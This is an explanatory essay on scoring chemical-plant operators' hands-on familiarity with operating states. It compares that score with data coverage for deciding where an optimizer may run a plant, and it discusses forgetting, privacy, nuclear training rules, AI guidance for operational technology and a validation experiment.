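The degree of human control, $a_i$, runs from 0 to 1. An hour of moving the coolant valve by hand might count as 1, an hour of choosing setpoints as 0.5 and an hour of watching as 0. The value for choosing setpoints should depend on the kind of failure after which operators would have to take over, because it is good practice for a failure that leaves the control loops in automatic but poor practice for one that disables them too. Most of the evidence for $a_i$ comes from mode tags and audit trails. ABB's workflow-mining tool, as Schmidt and colleagues describe it, already displays the number and duration of manual interventions in each region of a plant.

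The next weight, $p_{ij}$, is 1 if operator $j$ was at the console and 0 if not. If a roster lists three people on duty and no record shows who acted, each might get a weight of 1/3. The last factor allows for forgetting. The half-life $h$ is the time in which practice loses half its value, so if $h$ is one year, an hour of practice from two years ago counts as 15 minutes.

None of these weights can exceed 1, so an operator's familiarity with a state can be anything from zero up to $C(x)$.

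To score a whole crew, a plant should not add up its operators' values, because the optimizer can fail on anyone's shift. If one of 20 operators has done 36 hours of manual control in some state and the others have done none, the total is the same as if each had done 1.8 hours, but most takeovers would fall to someone with no practice. The lowest $F_j$ avoids this, though it drops to zero every time the plant hires someone. A low percentile, such as the second-lowest value among the 20, is less sensitive to a single new recruit. Where operators work in teams and can hand the console to whoever knows the state best, the plant could instead use

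$$\min_{\text{teams}}\; \max_{j \in \text{team}} F_j(x),$$

the best score on the weakest team. That assumes the best-practised member isn't on holiday.

### An invented example

Every number in this table is invented. For simplicity, $K$ is 1 inside each state and 0 outside it, only active manual control counts, and operators don't forget anything.

| | Steady production | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
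| Recorded hours | 4,000 | 60 |
| Share under active manual control | 3% | 90% |
| Hours of active manual control | 120 | 54 |
| Share of those hours by present staff | 30% | 50% |
| Present staff's manual hours | 36 | 27 |
| Average for each of 20 operators | 1.8 | 1.35 |

Coverage differs 67-fold between steady production and the start-up, but average operator experience differs by only a third. A threshold of 100 recorded hours would therefore separate two operations that the average operator has practiced almost equally, admitting steady production and excluding the start-up. Large imbalances in coverage are common in real plants. *Maximizing information from chemical engineering data sets* (2022) attributes the vast majority of recorded data from large processes to normal operation at a few routine points.

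Forgetting can reverse the order. Suppose the manual hours in steady production date from three years ago, just before MPC took over, and the start-up hours date from six months ago. If the value of practice halves every year, the average operator has the equivalent of 14 minutes' practice in steady production and 57 minutes in start-up.

But the averages don't show how the practice is distributed among operators. The 60 hours of start-up could be five start-ups of 12 hours each. If one operator ran the console each time, present staff ran only two or three of them, and at least 17 of the 20 operators have never done it, so the second-lowest score is zero. The 36 hours in steady production could have come in one-hour spells shared among all the operators, in which case the crew is better prepared for steady production than for start-up. An engineer would need the individual scores to find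 this out.

### Experience that the historian does not hold

An operator may have had much of their practice on a simulator or at another plant. If each of the 20 operators did one four-hour start-up on a simulator, and the plant counted simulator time at half value, each would gain two hours, more than the 1.35 hours they got from the real start-ups. Leaving out simulator time could therefore distort $F_j$ badly, but adding it is straightforward if the plant keeps training records. Time at a sister plant could be added in the same way, counted at a fraction that depends on how similar the two plants are.

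Simulator hours may still be poor preparation for taking over from an optimizer. According to *Shadow operator* (2023), which proposes a training method for air-separation plants, simulators are widespread in control rooms, but the usual training ignores advanced control and optimization software entirely. An operator could have practised a start-up many times on a simulator without ever taking over halfway through from software that had been running it differently.

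Operators can also cope with states they have never met, because they understand how the plant works. *Preferential Mixture-of-Experts* (2021) gives some reason to think this matters most where records are sparse. This machine-learning study combines a learned model with human decision rules and relies on the rules as much as possible. The rules were most useful where data were scarcer and predictions less accurate, but this was an empirical finding without a theoretical guarantee, and the study did not involve process plants. If operators' reasoning has a similar advantage, banning every state with a low $F_j$ would exclude some states they could handle. A low score is better used as a reason to ask the operator about the state or test them on it in a simulator.

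A high score can also mislead, because the formula counts hours of control whether or not the operator could see what was happening. An analyst could give no credit for hours when an important instrument was out of range, but someone would have to know that it was, and at Texas City the reading looked plausible.

### Missing names and uncertain settings

Many plants will not be able to fill in $p_{ij}$ for older records. Amazu and colleagues mention an earlier analysis at a gas producer where the way the company recorded its data made it hard to extract useful measures of operator behaviour. An analyst can still calculate a range for the present staff's hours. Suppose rosters attribute 20 of the 54 manual start-up hours to present staff and 20 to people who have left, and the roster for the other 14 is missing. The present staff's total then lies between 20 and 34 hours, or 1.0 to 1.7 hours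 each. This range is wide, but it is far more informative about the crew than the 60 hours of coverage.

The half-life is also uncertain, because no experiment gives a rate of forgetting for experienced operators. In the invented example, steady production is more familiar than start-up on average only if the half-life exceeds about six years. An analyst who is confident that the half-life is shorter can rank the two states without knowing its exact value.

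The width of the kernel is a more serious problem. Suppose an operator has 200 recent hours of manual control at 80% load and none at any other load, and the optimizer wants to run at 100%. Take

$$K = e^{-d^2/2\ell^2},$$

where $d$ is the difference in load and $\ell$ is the distance over which experience carries over. If $\ell$ is 5 percentage points, the 200 hours count as four minutes at full load. If it is 10 points, they count as 27 hours, and if it is 20 points, as 121 hours. The laboratory experiments suggest that skill in a new task may not spread far between states, but they can't fix $\ell$ for a reactor and a veteran. The right width for a person also need not match the right width for a model. A plant that had to choose $\ell$ by guesswork could use $F_j$ to find states with almost no nearby practice under any plausible width, and should be wary of finer rankings.

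### Keeping records on individuals

Operators may have good reasons to object to a score with their name on it. A manager could use it in a disciplinary case or to decide whom to lay off. Operators who know that manual hours raise their score might also put loops in manual just to raise it, which could make the plant run worse. Amazu and colleagues prefer process logs to eye trackers and brain-activity caps partly because operators may find wearable devices intrusive. However, the log keeps running even when an operator would take off a wearable device.

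US nuclear plants already keep records of each operator's practice. The US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) requires power-reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under another operator's direction before resuming. The rules also list 27 control tasks and faults to practise, where they apply to the plant's design. Operators practise 12 of them every year, including start-up, shutdown and manual control of feedwater, and the other 15 every two years, including the malfunction of an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction. Practice on a sufficiently similar simulator counts. The plant keeps each person's training records until their licence is due for renewal. The regulator can approve a different training programme in place of the list.

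These rules account for forgetting by setting a deadline. For a yearly task, a start-up 11 months ago meets the requirement and one 13 months ago does not, whereas a half-life of one year would count them as 53% and 47% of a fresh one. The deadline is cruder but much easier to check. Because the list is organised by task, an operator could satisfy it without having practised at the production rate that an optimizer prefers.

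Nuclear operators accept such records as a condition of holding a licence. A chemical plant would have to agree its own terms with staff and their unions. It could let each operator and the training department see individual scores, and tell managers only how many people on each shift are well practised in each state. Even this would not be fully anonymous, because everyone on a crew of five can probably guess who scored zero.

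### Cheaper sources

A plant could learn about operator familiarity by asking the operators. An engineer might print trends from 20 past periods, remove the dates, and ask each operator whether they have run the plant by hand in that state, how long ago, and how willing they would be to take over there now. At 90 seconds a plot, this would take half an hour per operator, or ten hours for a staff of 20. The answers would reflect simulator practice, work at other plants and causal understanding, which the historian does not record.

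Asking operators how familiar they are with a plant state would also pick up misplaced confidence. Airline pilots have rated their manual flying higher than their simulator results justified, and volunteers running Dienes and Fahey's simulated sugar factory could recognise a situation without knowing what to do in it. The engineer can check for this by including a few plots of states the plant has never visited. If operators say they have run the plant in those states, their other answers deserve less trust. Asking operators what they would do first, and having colleagues mark the answers, is probably a better test than asking how confident they are.

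| Source | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operators' ratings of plotted states | Practice and knowledge from outside the plant | Confidence may exceed skill |
| Training records | Who practised which task on a simulator, and when | Attending a session is not the same as doing well in it |
| Shift logs and alarm data | When the plant was in trouble, and sometimes why | Little information about routine manual work |
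| Scores from outside experts | A judgement even where there are no data | Coarse, and dependent on the expert |

Some of this work fits into jobs engineers already do. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022), a guide to preparing plant data, recommends asking plant personnel for the normal operating range of each variable and using shift logs and alarm data to find abnormal conditions. An engineer asking about normal ranges could also ask who has run the plant outside them.

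Nuclear safety analysts have long used expert scores, but not all of them treat familiarity separately. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has a method for estimating human error that classes familiarity with the scenario as a task feature and training as a personnel feature. *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (2026) instead combines knowledge, proficiency and scenario familiarity in a single five-level score for training. Its data came from expert evaluations and 212 reports of events at nuclear plants between 2007 and 2021. A combined score could give a well-trained operator in an unfamiliar state the same mark as a less well-trained operator who has often worked in that state. Separating familiarity from training, as the NRC does, is more useful for deciding which states an optimizer may move the plant into.

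### What the agencies' guidance asks for

Government guidance on AI in industrial plants recognises that operators may lose manual skills but does not connect this loss to particular operating states. On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from seven countries published voluntary guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. It suggests maintaining operators' competence, training them to check AI outputs against other sensors, and writing clear procedures for interventions.

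The agencies also ask owners to understand the states in which an AI system can fail to give accurate results, which is close to asking for a map of the model-valid region. They do not seem to ask for a corresponding map of the states that operators can run by hand, although other parts of their advice depend on it. They advise owners to set thresholds at which the plant falls back to non-AI systems, and to make sure it can revert to traditional automation or manual control. A threshold based on poor AI performance is likely to trigger a fallback where the model is unreliable. If the plant reverts to manual control, the crew has to take over in that state, even if no one has practised running the plant in it.

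The guidance says that building good datasets requires operators' expertise and that safety-related edge cases are hard to capture. It advises owners to protect personal information in plant data, which would apply to any record of $p_{ij}$. It also advises them to log the AI's actions under an identity distinct from those of users and other machines. The agencies want this for compliance and post-incident investigations, but the same log would help an analyst to set $a_i$. A plant that followed the advice from the day it installed an optimizer would at least have a record of which later moves the software had made.

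### Comparing the two measures

The decisive test is whether $F$ predicts how well operators take over better than $C$ does, among states where the optimizer's model is equally accurate. The states need to be matched on model error because a process that is hard to predict is probably also hard for people to control. Without matching, coverage might appear to predict operators' performance only because coverage and performance are both worse where the plant behaves erratically.

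A plant with a realistic simulator could run the comparison. Researchers would choose states with similar model error but different combinations of coverage and familiarity, such as a high production rate that MPC has held for years and a start-up that the crew performs by hand. Operators would then take over at unannounced moments. For each takeover, the researchers would record a score $Y$, based for instance on the largest temperature deviation and the time needed to reach a stable state, and fit

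$$Y_{jx} = u_j + \beta_F \log(1 + F_j(x)) + \beta_C \log(1 + C(x)) + \beta_D D(x) + \varepsilon_{jx}.$$

Here $u_j$ is operator $j$'s general ability, $D(x)$ is the difficulty of the state and $\varepsilon_{jx}$ is the unexplained remainder. The logarithms reflect an assumption that operators learn more from the first hour of practice than from the hundredth. Researchers could estimate difficulty from the scores of trained operators who have no experience of this plant. Leaving difficulty out would bias the estimates for both measures, since start-ups are hard and have little coverage.

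Historian coverage of a given plant state is the same for every operator, so it cannot explain why one operator performs better in that state than another. If $F$ is a good measure of familiarity, it should help explain the difference. But supervisors may assign difficult start-ups to their best operators, who would then score high on both familiarity and performance. To separate the effect of practice from talent, researchers could randomly choose the states in which each operator gets several hours of extra simulator practice, then test everyone a month later. The extra practice would raise $F$, provided $F$ includes simulator time, without changing the historian.

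They could also raise $C$ without giving anyone practice, by letting the optimizer run the real plant for longer in some states while the crew watches. If takeovers from those states improved, watching should get more than the zero weight it had in the invented example. The experiment with the leaky cans suggests watching might help, at least while the plant stays on paths the crew has seen.

A test at one plant would be fairly weak. If 20 operators each took over once in a state they had practised and once in a comparable state they had not, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation, and could easily miss a smaller one. Several plants could pool their results to strengthen the test. The design could also draw on existing data. The NRC has published part of a database of licensed operators' performance in simulator training and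 experiments, with records up to March 2019. It covers tasks such as detecting alarms and diagnosing the situation, and factors that may have influenced performance. Researchers would still have to find out how much plant data exists for conditions close to each simulated scenario before they could compare familiarity with coverage.

If $F$ predicted performance and $C$ added nothing, plants would have good reason to pay for rosters and audit trails. If $C$ predicted performance just as well, they could avoid that work and the privacy dispute. If neither predicted much after the researchers adjusted for general ability and difficulty, a plant would probably do better to spend the money on teaching operators how the process works.
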